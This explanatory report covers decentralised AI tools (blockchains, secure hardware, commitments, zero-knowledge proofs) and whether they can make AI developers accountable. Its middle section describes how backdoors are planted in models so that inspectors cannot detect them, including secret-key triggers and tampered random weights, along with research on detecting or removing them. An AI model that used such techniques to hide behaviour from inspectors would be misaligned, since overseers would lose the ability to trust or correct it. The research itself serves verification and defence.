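# Decentralised AI Development with Blockchains and Secure Hardware: Accountability and the Concentration of Power

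## What decentralised AI proposes and the tools it uses

Decentralised AI is artificial intelligence that many parties train, run or govern together, with no single party in control. Its proponents want to build AI systems with tools already widely used with cryptocurrencies: shared public records called blockchains, processors with protected areas that even the machine's operator cannot read, and mathematical proofs that a computer did a calculation correctly. They hope these tools will let outsiders check what AI developers do and prevent any one company or state from controlling the technology.

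### How an AI system comes about, and who decides

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps until the outputs fit a body of examples or score highly on some measure. Inference uses the trained weights to respond to new input, as a chatbot does with each question. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two FLOP per weight for each word fragment it writes, so a model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion FLOP per fragment. Training takes roughly three times as many for each fragment of text in the data, which can contain trillions of fragments.

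*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from an academic research initiative with industry funding, covers the stages of an AI system from data collection through training, validation, deployment and maintenance to governance. At a large laboratory, one company makes the decisions at almost every stage. Its staff gather and filter the data, choose the algorithms, and train the model in data centres the company owns or rents. They also choose the benchmarks, the scope of the safety tests and the results a model must reach before release. Afterwards, the company runs inference on its own servers, sets the price and terms of use, and can alter or withdraw the model at will. Allen and colleagues see the industry moving further in this direction as providers also bring data work and applications in-house.

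The company also controls governance, meaning it decides, within the law, what the model should and should not do. The Collective Constitutional AI project, in which the AI company Anthropic took part, was one experiment with wider participation. Members of the public proposed and voted on written principles for a model, and the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. Allen and colleagues find that developers have explored such methods but have not meaningfully adopted them.

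Some developers publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer then gives up most of its control over how the model is operated, but it has still chosen the data and done the training alone. Even with the weights, users have no generally effective way to find a backdoor that somebody planted during training.

### Checking and control

Proponents of decentralised AI make two promises, either of which can be fulfilled without the other. The first is that outsiders will be able to check what a developer or operator did instead of taking its word. The second is that many parties will make decisions about AI instead of a few.

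A single company can serve a chatbot from protected processors. Before a user's device sends a question, the server supplies a signed statement of the code it is running, and the device compares this with the code the company has published. If the hardware is secure, the user knows which program will handle the question and that the company's staff cannot read it. According to Allen and colleagues, providers including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud already offer protected inference commercially. But the company still decides which model to offer and to whom, and it can shut down the service at any time without its users' consent.

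An open network might let thousands of strangers lend out their graphics processors and let its members vote on the rules. When a user pays for an answer from a large model and receives a plausible paragraph, neither the user nor the voting members can tell whether the machine ran that model or a smaller, cheaper one while its owner kept the difference. Spreading control over many strangers does not remove the temptation to substitute a weaker model. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI projects by Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), points to the same temptation at centralised providers, who could charge for a premium model and secretly serve a weaker one.

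One of the two promises mostly depends on the other. A community that votes on how to train a model needs a way to check that the people running the machines followed the vote. Allen and colleagues observe that such decisions cannot be enforced effectively without mature methods for verifying training. The company with protected servers, by contrast, can let users check its code without holding any votes.

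One party can also control an AI system that runs on many machines. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish *distributed* AI, where one owner divides the work among many devices, from *decentralised* AI, where no central party governs the system. In ordinary federated learning, for example, phones or hospitals train a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The data stay in place, but whoever runs the server coordinates the whole process. In decentralised federated learning, a shared protocol replaces the server.

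### What each tool guarantees

Security engineers sort guarantees into integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality means that the inputs, outputs or program are hidden from people who should not see them. Availability means that users can still use the system, even when somebody wants to shut them out.

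The simplest tool is the hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A developer who publishes a model's hash makes a commitment to that file, because anyone who later obtains a file can check whether it is the same one. To commit to something easily guessed, such as a yes or a no, the developer first mixes in a secret random number, since otherwise anyone could hash both answers and compare. A commitment doesn't show that the model is good or that any server is running it.

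A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in common. Allen and colleagues liken it to a bulletin board on which participants can post but from which nobody can remove anything. The computers that maintain it, often called validators, follow a protocol for agreeing on each addition, so that every reader sees the same finalised record and valid entries get in even when some validators would rather exclude them. To subvert this process, an attacker has to control many independent parties at once. Reliability varies in practice. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other chains have had repeated ones. Blockchains also have two drawbacks for AI, which are that everything on the board is public unless the builders add further cryptography, and that every validator repeats every computation. Having each of a thousand validators redo 140 billion operations for every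 fragment of a chatbot's answer would be prohibitively expensive. AI projects therefore run their models elsewhere and use the chain to record commitments, make payments and settle disputes.

Those payments and disputes run through smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that validators execute when set conditions are met. Nobody can block or change the outcome as long as the chain is sound and the contract's developers left no override. A contract can use only data already on the chain, so outside facts have to come in through an oracle, a service that relays data and can verify where it came from, but not whether it is accurate.

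Tokens are units that the blockchain credits to an owner. AI networks use them as pay, and often as votes. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that governs shared funds or software by token voting, usually with one vote per token and with smart contracts carrying out some of the decisions. Tokens also serve as stake, a deposit that a participant locks up and loses in part or whole (slashing) if someone shows that the participant misbehaved. Stake is meant to deter cheating. If a participant gains *g* from a false answer and has a chance *p* of being caught and losing a deposit *S*, then cheating is profitable on average whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *S*, leaving other penalties aside. With a deposit of $1,000 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught, cheating is profitable on average for any gain above $10.

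Optimistic verification relies on staked deposits. The network accepts a result unless somebody disputes it in time. In a dispute, the parties narrow their disagreement to a single step, the contract recomputes that step, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit. This requires at least one person who has the inputs, recomputes the result, and disputes it if it is wrong.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Most phones have one, for example to protect face or fingerprint data, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has offered TEEs on its H100 processors for AI since June 2024. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement identifying the code inside the TEE. Users no longer have to trust the operator's software, but they still have to trust the manufacturer and whoever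 guards the machine against physical attack.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement holds without learning anything else. In AI, a provider usually publishes a commitment to its weights *θ*, receives an input *x*, computes the output *y* = *f*(*θ*, *x*), and attaches a short proof that weights matching the commitment turn *x* into *y*. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights and with much less work than repeating the computation, and the check can also run in a smart contract. Whoever constructs the proof needs all the data in readable form, so the provider can still see a user's question even if the proof hides it from everyone else. Constructing the proof also takes a great deal of computation, which is the main reason providers of large models do not routinely supply one.

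Secure multi-party computation lets parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. For example, a hospital and a company could use it while keeping the hospital's records and the company's model weights private. The method does not by itself produce a proof that an outsider could check afterwards.

The table follows the descriptions that Allen and colleagues give of the individual tools.

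| Tool | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Fixes a file; no evidence about a computation | Hides the file until its owner reveals it | None | The hash function |
| Public blockchain with smart contracts | Yes, for programs small enough for every validator to repeat | None by default | Strong, including against censorship | That no small group controls the validators |
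| Optimistic verification with stake | Yes, if someone disputes a false result in time | None by default; checkers need the inputs | For the record and the dispute, through the blockchain | At least one attentive checker, and a large enough deposit |
| TEE | Yes, through attestation | Yes, also towards the operator | None; the operator can switch the machine off | The manufacturer, the machine's surroundings, and the absence of leaks |
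| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, through the proof | Yes, towards everyone except the prover | None; the prover can refuse to work | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Multi-party computation | No proof for outsiders | Yes, among the participants | None by itself | That the participants do not collude |

Of these tools, only the blockchain offers strong availability, but it is weak on confidentiality, so many designs combine it with another tool. For example, a model may run inside a TEE while a smart contract checks the processor's signature and releases the payment. The blockchain is also the only tool that depends on decentralisation. Allen and colleagues call TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs "agnostic" about it, since both work as well on one company's servers as among strangers. Someone who wants to be able to check AI developers, but does not mind if there are only a few of them, can use these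 two tools without adopting most of the rest of decentralised AI.

The table uses "integrity" in a narrow sense. If a model's weights encode a prejudice, its answer will be prejudiced even if a valid proof shows that the model ran correctly.

### Where the idea came from

Work on distributed AI began in the 1970s, and Kersic and Turkanovic note that early authors often called it "decentralised AI", although a single organisation usually owned all the machines. The term took on its present meaning with Bitcoin, which started in 2009 as a payment system without a central operator, and with Ethereum, which extended the blockchain to general programs.

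An early attempt to apply this to AI was SingularityNET, for which a team including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the roboticist David Hanson issued a white paper in 2017. They planned a marketplace in which AI programs would hire one another. As The Innovator (2017) described the design, smart contracts would let the programs exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other automatically in tokens, and any participant could post a request. The white paper, in a passage that Bitcoin Magazine quotes, argued from commercial convenience: AI programs could "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility", and offer small services to any customer. The political aim is explicit in the second version, where SingularityNET_PLACEHOLDER

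SingularityNET (2019) declared that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, not only a few powerful institutions. A contract for hiring a program settles who owes what to whom, but it cannot by itself show whether the program did its computation properly.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a separate group with no particular interest in tokens, addressed that gap in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies had begun to publish ethics principles, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of knowing whether a company followed them. The group proposed using verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof. For example, a user might want to verify how private a translation service is, or a developer might want to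 verify that its competitors are not cutting corners.

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations about institutions (such as outside audits), software and hardware. One asked industry and universities to develop security features for AI processors, and NVIDIA introduced its protected mode four years later. None of the ten calls for a blockchain or would take a model away from its developer. Brundage and colleagues also warned that verification would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and because governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

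The two lines of work have since come together. Allen and colleagues treat decentralising AI and securing it as separate opportunities within one field. They find that proofs and protected hardware offer usable ways to make AI systems harder to tamper with, but that mainstream AI has not yet adopted decentralised governance and infrastructure to any real extent.

### The kinds of project today

How many projects count as decentralised depends on the definition. Lui and colleagues count a system if it meets "some or all" of five criteria, which concern whether data stay with their owners, whether computing is peer-to-peer, who owns the model, how rewards flow, and who governs. A network with thousands of machine owners can therefore pass even if one team writes all the rules. Allen and colleagues use a stricter definition, which is the useful one for questions of power. They require that no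 single entity or small cluster can exert meaningful control, and note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

Lui and colleagues also put the idea of training without a centre into mathematical form. Each participant *i* holds its own copy of the weights, wᵢ, and its own data, on which the model makes an error Lᵢ. It first improves its copy a little, with a step size η:

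wᵢ′ = wᵢ − η∇Lᵢ(wᵢ)

It then exchanges results with its neighbours and takes a weighted average, in which Wᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* gives to neighbour *j*:

wᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ wⱼ′

The table of weights W describes which participants are neighbours, whereas in a centralised system they would all report to one server. Under suitable conditions, the copies converge on the same best solution. These conditions include convexity, which roughly means that the error has a single valley. Large neural networks do not meet this condition, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works for them.

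Their taxonomy divides a model's life into four phases: proposing a task, preparing for training, training, and use. Most projects in the preparation phase supply data or computing power. Vana and Ocean turn datasets into tokens so that contributors can earn from them, and Vana has validators score how much each contribution improves a model. Akash and io.net run markets for renting processors. Gensyn also supplies computing power, but adds staking and a procedure for verifying that a machine completed its task.

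In the training phase, Bittensor pays participants in tokens according to how validators rate their contributions, FLock.io ties rewards to performance and stake, and Numerai combines models that participants submit independently. This group overlaps with internet-scale training, in which computers with different owners train one model over ordinary internet connections. Lui and colleagues include in this group Prime Intellect, a company that pursues internet-scale training, although its design relies on a central server and does not explicitly mention a blockchain.

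Projects for using finished models fall into inference services, networks of AI agents (programs that act towards goals on their own) and marketplaces. Among the inference services, Sertn attaches zero-knowledge proofs to inference, while ORA relies on optimistic verification. Fetch.AI lets agents trade with one another. The taxonomy still lists SingularityNET as a marketplace where developers publish and sell models, alongside newer marketplaces such as Sahara AI.

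Methods that check the computation itself are most common among the inference projects. For many of the other projects, Lui and colleagues list agreement among validators or a participant's reputation as the security guarantee. Agreement among validators protects the record of who did what and who was paid, which is a weaker assurance than evidence that the work was done correctly.

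## What a public record can and cannot show about an AI system

Many decentralised AI projects use a blockchain mainly to keep records, in the hope that outsiders who can see what developers did can hold them to account. Developers will rarely publish everything, because their data and weights may be secret, under copyright or too large, but they can publish commitments to them instead. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could commit to their training data, algorithms, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) and the safeguards on the finished model.

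### Finding one record among a million

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,048,576 (2²⁰) documents. If the developer publishes a single hash of the whole collection, an auditor who wants to check one document needs all the others as well. If it publishes a separate hash for each document, the list takes up about 34 megabytes, and every validator of a public blockchain would have to store it. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains after 20 rounds. This last hash, called the root, depends on every document, and the developer needs to publish only its 32 bytes.

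Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, give the exact rule for a system of public logs that uses such trees. The hash function is SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two strings:

document hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ document)

pair hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a document.

In a collection of eight documents, numbered 0 to 7, an auditor checking document 2 needs three hashes from the developer: the hash of document 3, the hash that covers documents 0 and 1, and the hash that covers documents 4 to 7. The auditor hashes document 2, combines that hash with the other three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. If they match, the document was in the collection when the developer published the root, because a forger would need to find a second input with the same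 hash. For 1,048,576 documents the auditor needs 20 hashes (640 bytes), and doubling the collection adds one more.

The developer can build a second tree for its checkpoints, hash its code and final weights, and put the few resulting hashes on a blockchain. If it later adds documents, it can prove that it left the earlier ones unchanged. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, this proof needs at most 22 hashes even after the collection has doubled.

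Showing that a document was absent from the training data is much harder than showing that it was included. A novelist checking that her book was not used would need to see the hash of every document. If the developer had sorted the hashes and let somebody check the order, she would need to see only the two neighbouring entries between which her book's hash would fall. Even then, she could rule out only that exact file, because a copy with one changed comma would have a different hash.

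### From a record to accountability

A public record can make a developer accountable only if nobody has altered it, it matches what happened, it leaves out nothing important, and somebody can understand it and act on it.

A sound public blockchain prevents a developer from replacing its hashes after a scandal, or showing one list to regulators and another to customers, as it could if it kept them on its own website. Each entry also shows that the file existed by a certain date. This protection usually covers only the hashes, not the files themselves, which can be large. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and so does each checkpoint. Allen and colleagues find that existing systems appear to keep much of their training data and checkpoints off the chain, where users often cannot access them. If the developer deletes the files, the hashes remain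 but nobody can check anything against them.

A blockchain does not guarantee that an entry was true when it was recorded. A developer could publish the hash of a dataset that contains no pirated books and then train on one that does. Allen and colleagues argue that a ledger protects the integrity of claims but does not verify them. They give the example of someone who displays an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures. The photograph then carries valid credentials showing that a physical camera took it, and putting those credentials on a blockchain only makes them permanent.

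An auditor with access to the files might try to repeat the training and compare the weights. Allen and colleagues consider this infeasible "even in principle" for most training, because two runs on the same data rarely end with identical weights. Training involves random choices, and processors round their results slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers. This is probably too strong, since a developer can fix the random choices and the order of additions in advance, although doing so slows training somewhat. The auditor would still have to pay for a second training run. Entries about a model's use have the same weakness, since someone can record that model X gave answer Z to question Y even if model X never ran.

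Commitments still restrict a dishonest developer. It has to decide on its account at the time of training, before it knows what investigators will ask. A court that later obtains the files can compare them with the hashes, and a developer that has published a false hash cannot correct it unnoticed.

Omissions are harder to deal with. A company could carefully document its public chatbot while training a second model without safeguards for its own use, and the published hashes would not reveal the second model. It could also train ten models and record only the one with the best safety scores. No ledger can expose these omissions by itself, because validators receive only what people submit. A complete record requires outside pressure, for example from customers or regulators who refuse any model without an entry.

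Finally, someone has to be able to use the record. A hash is unreadable, so auditors need access to the underlying files and the skill to interpret them. Allen and colleagues doubt that transparency will change much unless its advocates work out who will use it and for what. If the aim is to let people report the misuse of their data, for instance, someone also has to establish who owns the data and find a way to remove its influence from the model. They suspect that these problems are at least as hard as achieving transparency. Smart contracts can enforce some rules, for example by taking the deposit of a participant who fails to reveal a file by a deadline, but they cannot determine from a list of hashes that a model is dangerous or that its developer broke the law.

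### Transparent does not mean trustworthy

Allen and colleagues list as a misconception the belief that recording a model's data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy, and they find this belief in a widely cited IBM blog post. Even if the record is unaltered, true and complete, knowing the exact training data is not enough to predict how a model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also shape its behaviour. A hash of the weights reveals even less, and an inspector who has the weights themselves may still miss a backdoor.

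In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases finding a backdoor is practically impossible. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that does well on all the bank's tests. But the company also keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

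One version of the attack works on any model if the inspector can only query it. The company adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and overrides the normal answer when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An inspector with access to the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it.

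Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. This result is narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights keep the random values they started with while only the last layer learns. In the main version, each hidden unit *i* turns the input *x* into

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines decides the answer. The company chooses the gᵢ so that for a secret vector *k*, every product gᵢ·k is close to one half, give or take a whole number. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and with it the model's decision. To anyone who does not know *k*, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving problems about high-dimensional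 grids, called lattices, that cryptographers consider hard enough to protect messages against quantum computers.

The company in this construction runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A developer could therefore publish truthful commitments to its data, code and weights, add a valid proof that the code produced those weights, and still keep a backdoor. Publishing the random numbers would not help, because they show no sign of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues propose three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They add that these remedies are enough only when the trainer provides nothing but computing power. Most AI developers also choose the data and the design of the model, which gives them other ways to influence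 it.

### What later work has added

The proof for fully visible models does not extend to today's large language models, whose developers train every layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out that the key in the cosine construction gives its owner no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does. They mention a later extension to language models, but it relies on a technique for scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use.

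Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. A secret key lets the trainer find, for any input, a distant second input that the model treats as nearly identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such pairs. This could help an attacker get something past an automated filter. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, where a trainer reveals a pair to prove that it made the model.

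Some newer results favour the inspector. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure has to learn from those examples the hidden rule that triggers the backdoor. An inspector who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the inspector's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

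Inspectors often lack such labelled examples, which in practice come from adversarial testing or investigating an incident. Kaneko's result also does not cover backdoors introduced through the random numbers or direct changes to the weights. A developer controls both, so the result gives more assurance against outsiders who slip bad examples into a data set than against the developer.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two answers. The user repeats this several times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. That answer is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets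 *x* + *y* itself wrong, because each attempt uses random sums, most of which the program gets right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work on models whose correct answers lie close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. They call this preliminary evidence, and the right answers to questions people ask a chatbot follow no known formula of that kind.

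### Where public logs have worked

Public records can still be useful, as internet security shows. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that address. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates, and someone who obtains a false one can use it to impersonate the site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system that Laurie and colleagues specified and Stradling revised in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021).

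A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a public log, which is a continually growing Merkle tree. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. Many browsers now reject certificates that lack such promises from at least two logs. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. The system doesn't need tokens or agreement among validators, because anyone can compare Merkle roots to expose an operator who shows different people different versions of a log.

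In September 2015 a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google discovered it through the logs. Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the owners' knowledge, but *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec dismissed the employees involved (The Register, 2015), and Google told the company to improve its practices if it wanted to avoid problems in Google's products (SecurityWeek). Browser makers can carry out such threats. Chrome and Mozilla later announced that they would stop trusting new certificates from another authority, Entrust, because of concerns about its compliance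 with security standards (Cloudflare).

The logs help only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of an internet directory service that Cloudflare runs for millions of devices. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs and sells monitoring, yet it learned about the certificates from outsiders about a year and a half after Fina issued the first one. Its alerts did not cover numeric addresses, its filters could not handle the volume of notices, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Staff also misjudged the first two private warnings. Cloudflare found no sign of abuse, and it called the discovery lucky because most programs that use the directory service accept certificates that are not in any log.

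Monitoring a public record also takes a lot of resources. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) explains that a domain owner who wants to detect false certificates quickly has to download entire logs and monitor them continuously. Many owners instead hire a monitoring service, which they have to trust. *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023) adds that monitors cannot be sure they have received every certificate in a log.

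### How far AI development meets the same conditions

Certificate Transparency succeeded under favourable conditions. A certificate is useful only if its holder shows it to browsers, which can refuse it. Each certificate is a small public file that anyone can compare with the log. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered and has a strong reason to object to any others. A few browser makers can ruin a certificate authority by withdrawing their trust. AI models meet these conditions to different degrees, depending on how their developers use them.

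| Condition | Open-weight model | Model on the company's servers | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can refuse what is not in the log | Yes, if their software checks | Only if the server can prove which model it runs | No outside users |
| Outsiders can compare the item with its entry | Yes, by hashing the files | Only with secure hardware or a proof | No |
| Somebody can easily recognise a bad entry | A substituted file, yes; a harmful model, no | A harmful model, no | No |
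| Somebody can impose a penalty | Download sites and software makers can drop the model | Customers and regulators | Regulators, if they learn of the model |

The hardest condition to meet is that a bad entry must be easy to recognise. Google could tell that a Symantec certificate was bad because it had never ordered one from the company. People reading a log of AI models would have to judge from data and test results whether a model is safe, and experts disagree about that. The closest parallel to a website owner is an author who finds her own book in a list of training data. She can recognise it at once and has a reason to complain, but she can find it only if the developer lets her search the list.

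Models used only inside a company are the most worrying gap in a public record for anyone concerned about concentrated power. A company can gain a great deal from such a model, for example by using it for research or to plan its strategy. A browser can reject a website's certificate if it is missing from a public log, but there is no similar check on an internal model, so a duty to log these models would need inspectors who can find them.

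Open-weight models fit the conditions best, and published hashes already have a practical use for them. People often download weights from sites the developer does not run, where someone could have replaced the files. Allen and colleagues note that a developer can put the hashes of its models on a blockchain as a permanent reference. Users can then easily check their downloads against it without trusting the download site. A hash on the developer's website would serve most users just as well, but a public log also prevents the developer from giving one targeted user a different file and a matching hash. The user still has to know that the entry came from the developer. The check also works only for exact copies. Many people run versions compressed to fit a smaller computer or trained further for a special task, and every such version has a new hash, whether or not its maker was honest.

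## What it costs to prove that a computation was done correctly

A published hash lets people check a model they have downloaded, but not an answer from someone else's server. The most direct way to check such an answer is to run the same model on the same input and compare the results. This repeats the whole computation, and the checker needs a machine large enough to run the model and access to its weights, which many companies keep secret.

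The alternatives divide this burden differently. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does many times the original work so that anyone can check the answer in seconds. With optimistic verification, the provider does little extra work, but at least one other party has to repeat the computation. Statistical checks require little extra work from either side, but they catch fewer kinds of cheating.

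### How a neural network becomes a proof

Once the provider has committed to its weights, it has to show for each answer that every operation between the user's input and the output was correct.

Most of the work consists of matrix multiplications, for which there is a shortcut. Suppose the provider claims that two *n* × *n* matrices A and B multiply to C. Calculating the product in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a list *r* of *n* random numbers and check whether

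A(B*r*) = C*r*

which takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. Proof systems do their arithmetic on a kind of clock, where the count returns to zero on reaching a prime number *p*, and a false C passes this check with a probability of at most 1/*p*. Many provers for language models use a related procedure, the sumcheck protocol, which spares the verifier from reading the matrices at all. The verifier needs only a few values that the provider opens from its commitments.

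Clock arithmetic works on whole numbers, while a model's weights are fractions. Developers therefore quantise the model, converting its numbers to whole numbers within a small range, and round the results after each multiplication to keep them small. Rounding is awkward to prove. To show that 137 divided by 16 rounds down to 8, the provider must prove both that 137 = 16 × 8 + 9 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. Without the second condition, the provider could claim the answer is 7, with a remainder of 25. The provider also has to show that no total went past *p*, since a false total that differs from the true one by exactly *p* would look correct.

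Non-linear functions are the other large expense. One of them, softmax, turns a list of scores *z* into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A few additions and multiplications cannot reproduce an exponential exactly, so the prover uses a fixed table of inputs and rounded outputs and proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table. Language models compute exponentials in softmax, which is part of attention. Attention relates each word fragment to the earlier ones and needs a score for every pair of fragments.

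*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion weights, computed its output correctly. The model has 64 layers with 40 sets of attention scores each, so a text of 4,096 fragments produces about 21 billion scores. Each score requires its own table lookup, and the whole proof contains 108 billion lookups. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores, which is why one text of 16,384 fragments took 398 seconds to prove and four texts of 4,096 took 253 seconds.

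*zkLLMPoT* (2026) found the same pattern in tests with 512 fragments on four models of between one and two billion weights. Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time, while the linear layers together took only 4 to 6 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, also identifies attention as the obstacle to larger models. In the same tests, EZKL, a general tool for converting neural networks into proofs, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine at a layer width smaller than that of the smallest GPT-2 model.

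### The largest models so far

zkLLM, an early system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-weight version and 2.4 seconds to verify it. In *zkGPT*, another early system, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved that answers from the much smaller GPT-2 were computed correctly.

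Once a reply exists, a single pass over the whole text yields the model's prediction at every position, so a prover doesn't need to start again for each fragment. This makes proofs much faster than people often suggest when they quote zkLLM's figures. *DiFR* (2025), for example, repeats an estimate that a reply of 2,000 fragments would take 18 days to prove, which is far too pessimistic because it multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000.

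In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each fragment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reported that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 fragments on the same model.

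The table compares these systems with DeepProve, an open-source prover that *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed on ordinary processors. The VerInf figures come from Infobae's reporting, and most of the others come from Solberg's comparison.

| System | Largest model in these tests | Fragments | Hardware | Time to prove | Time per fragment | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | One A100 graphics processor | 803 s | 0.39 s | 2.4 s (7-billion version) |
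| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | Not stated | 16-core processor | 22 s | – | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 | 32 processor threads | 526 s | 33 s | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | – | 14.3 hours | 51 s | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 graphics processor | 223 s | 0.009 s | 17 s per proof |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 92.5 s | 0.023 s | 19 s |

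The rows can't be compared directly because the systems use different hardware and prove different things. Solberg therefore divides each time by the number of weights and fragments. By that measure, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable. Part of Sable's gain comes from a newer graphics processor, and Sable, unlike zkLLM, doesn't hide the weights. But FlashProve also hides the weights, and its time falls within Sable's range, so most of the progress since 2024 did not come from dropping zero knowledge.

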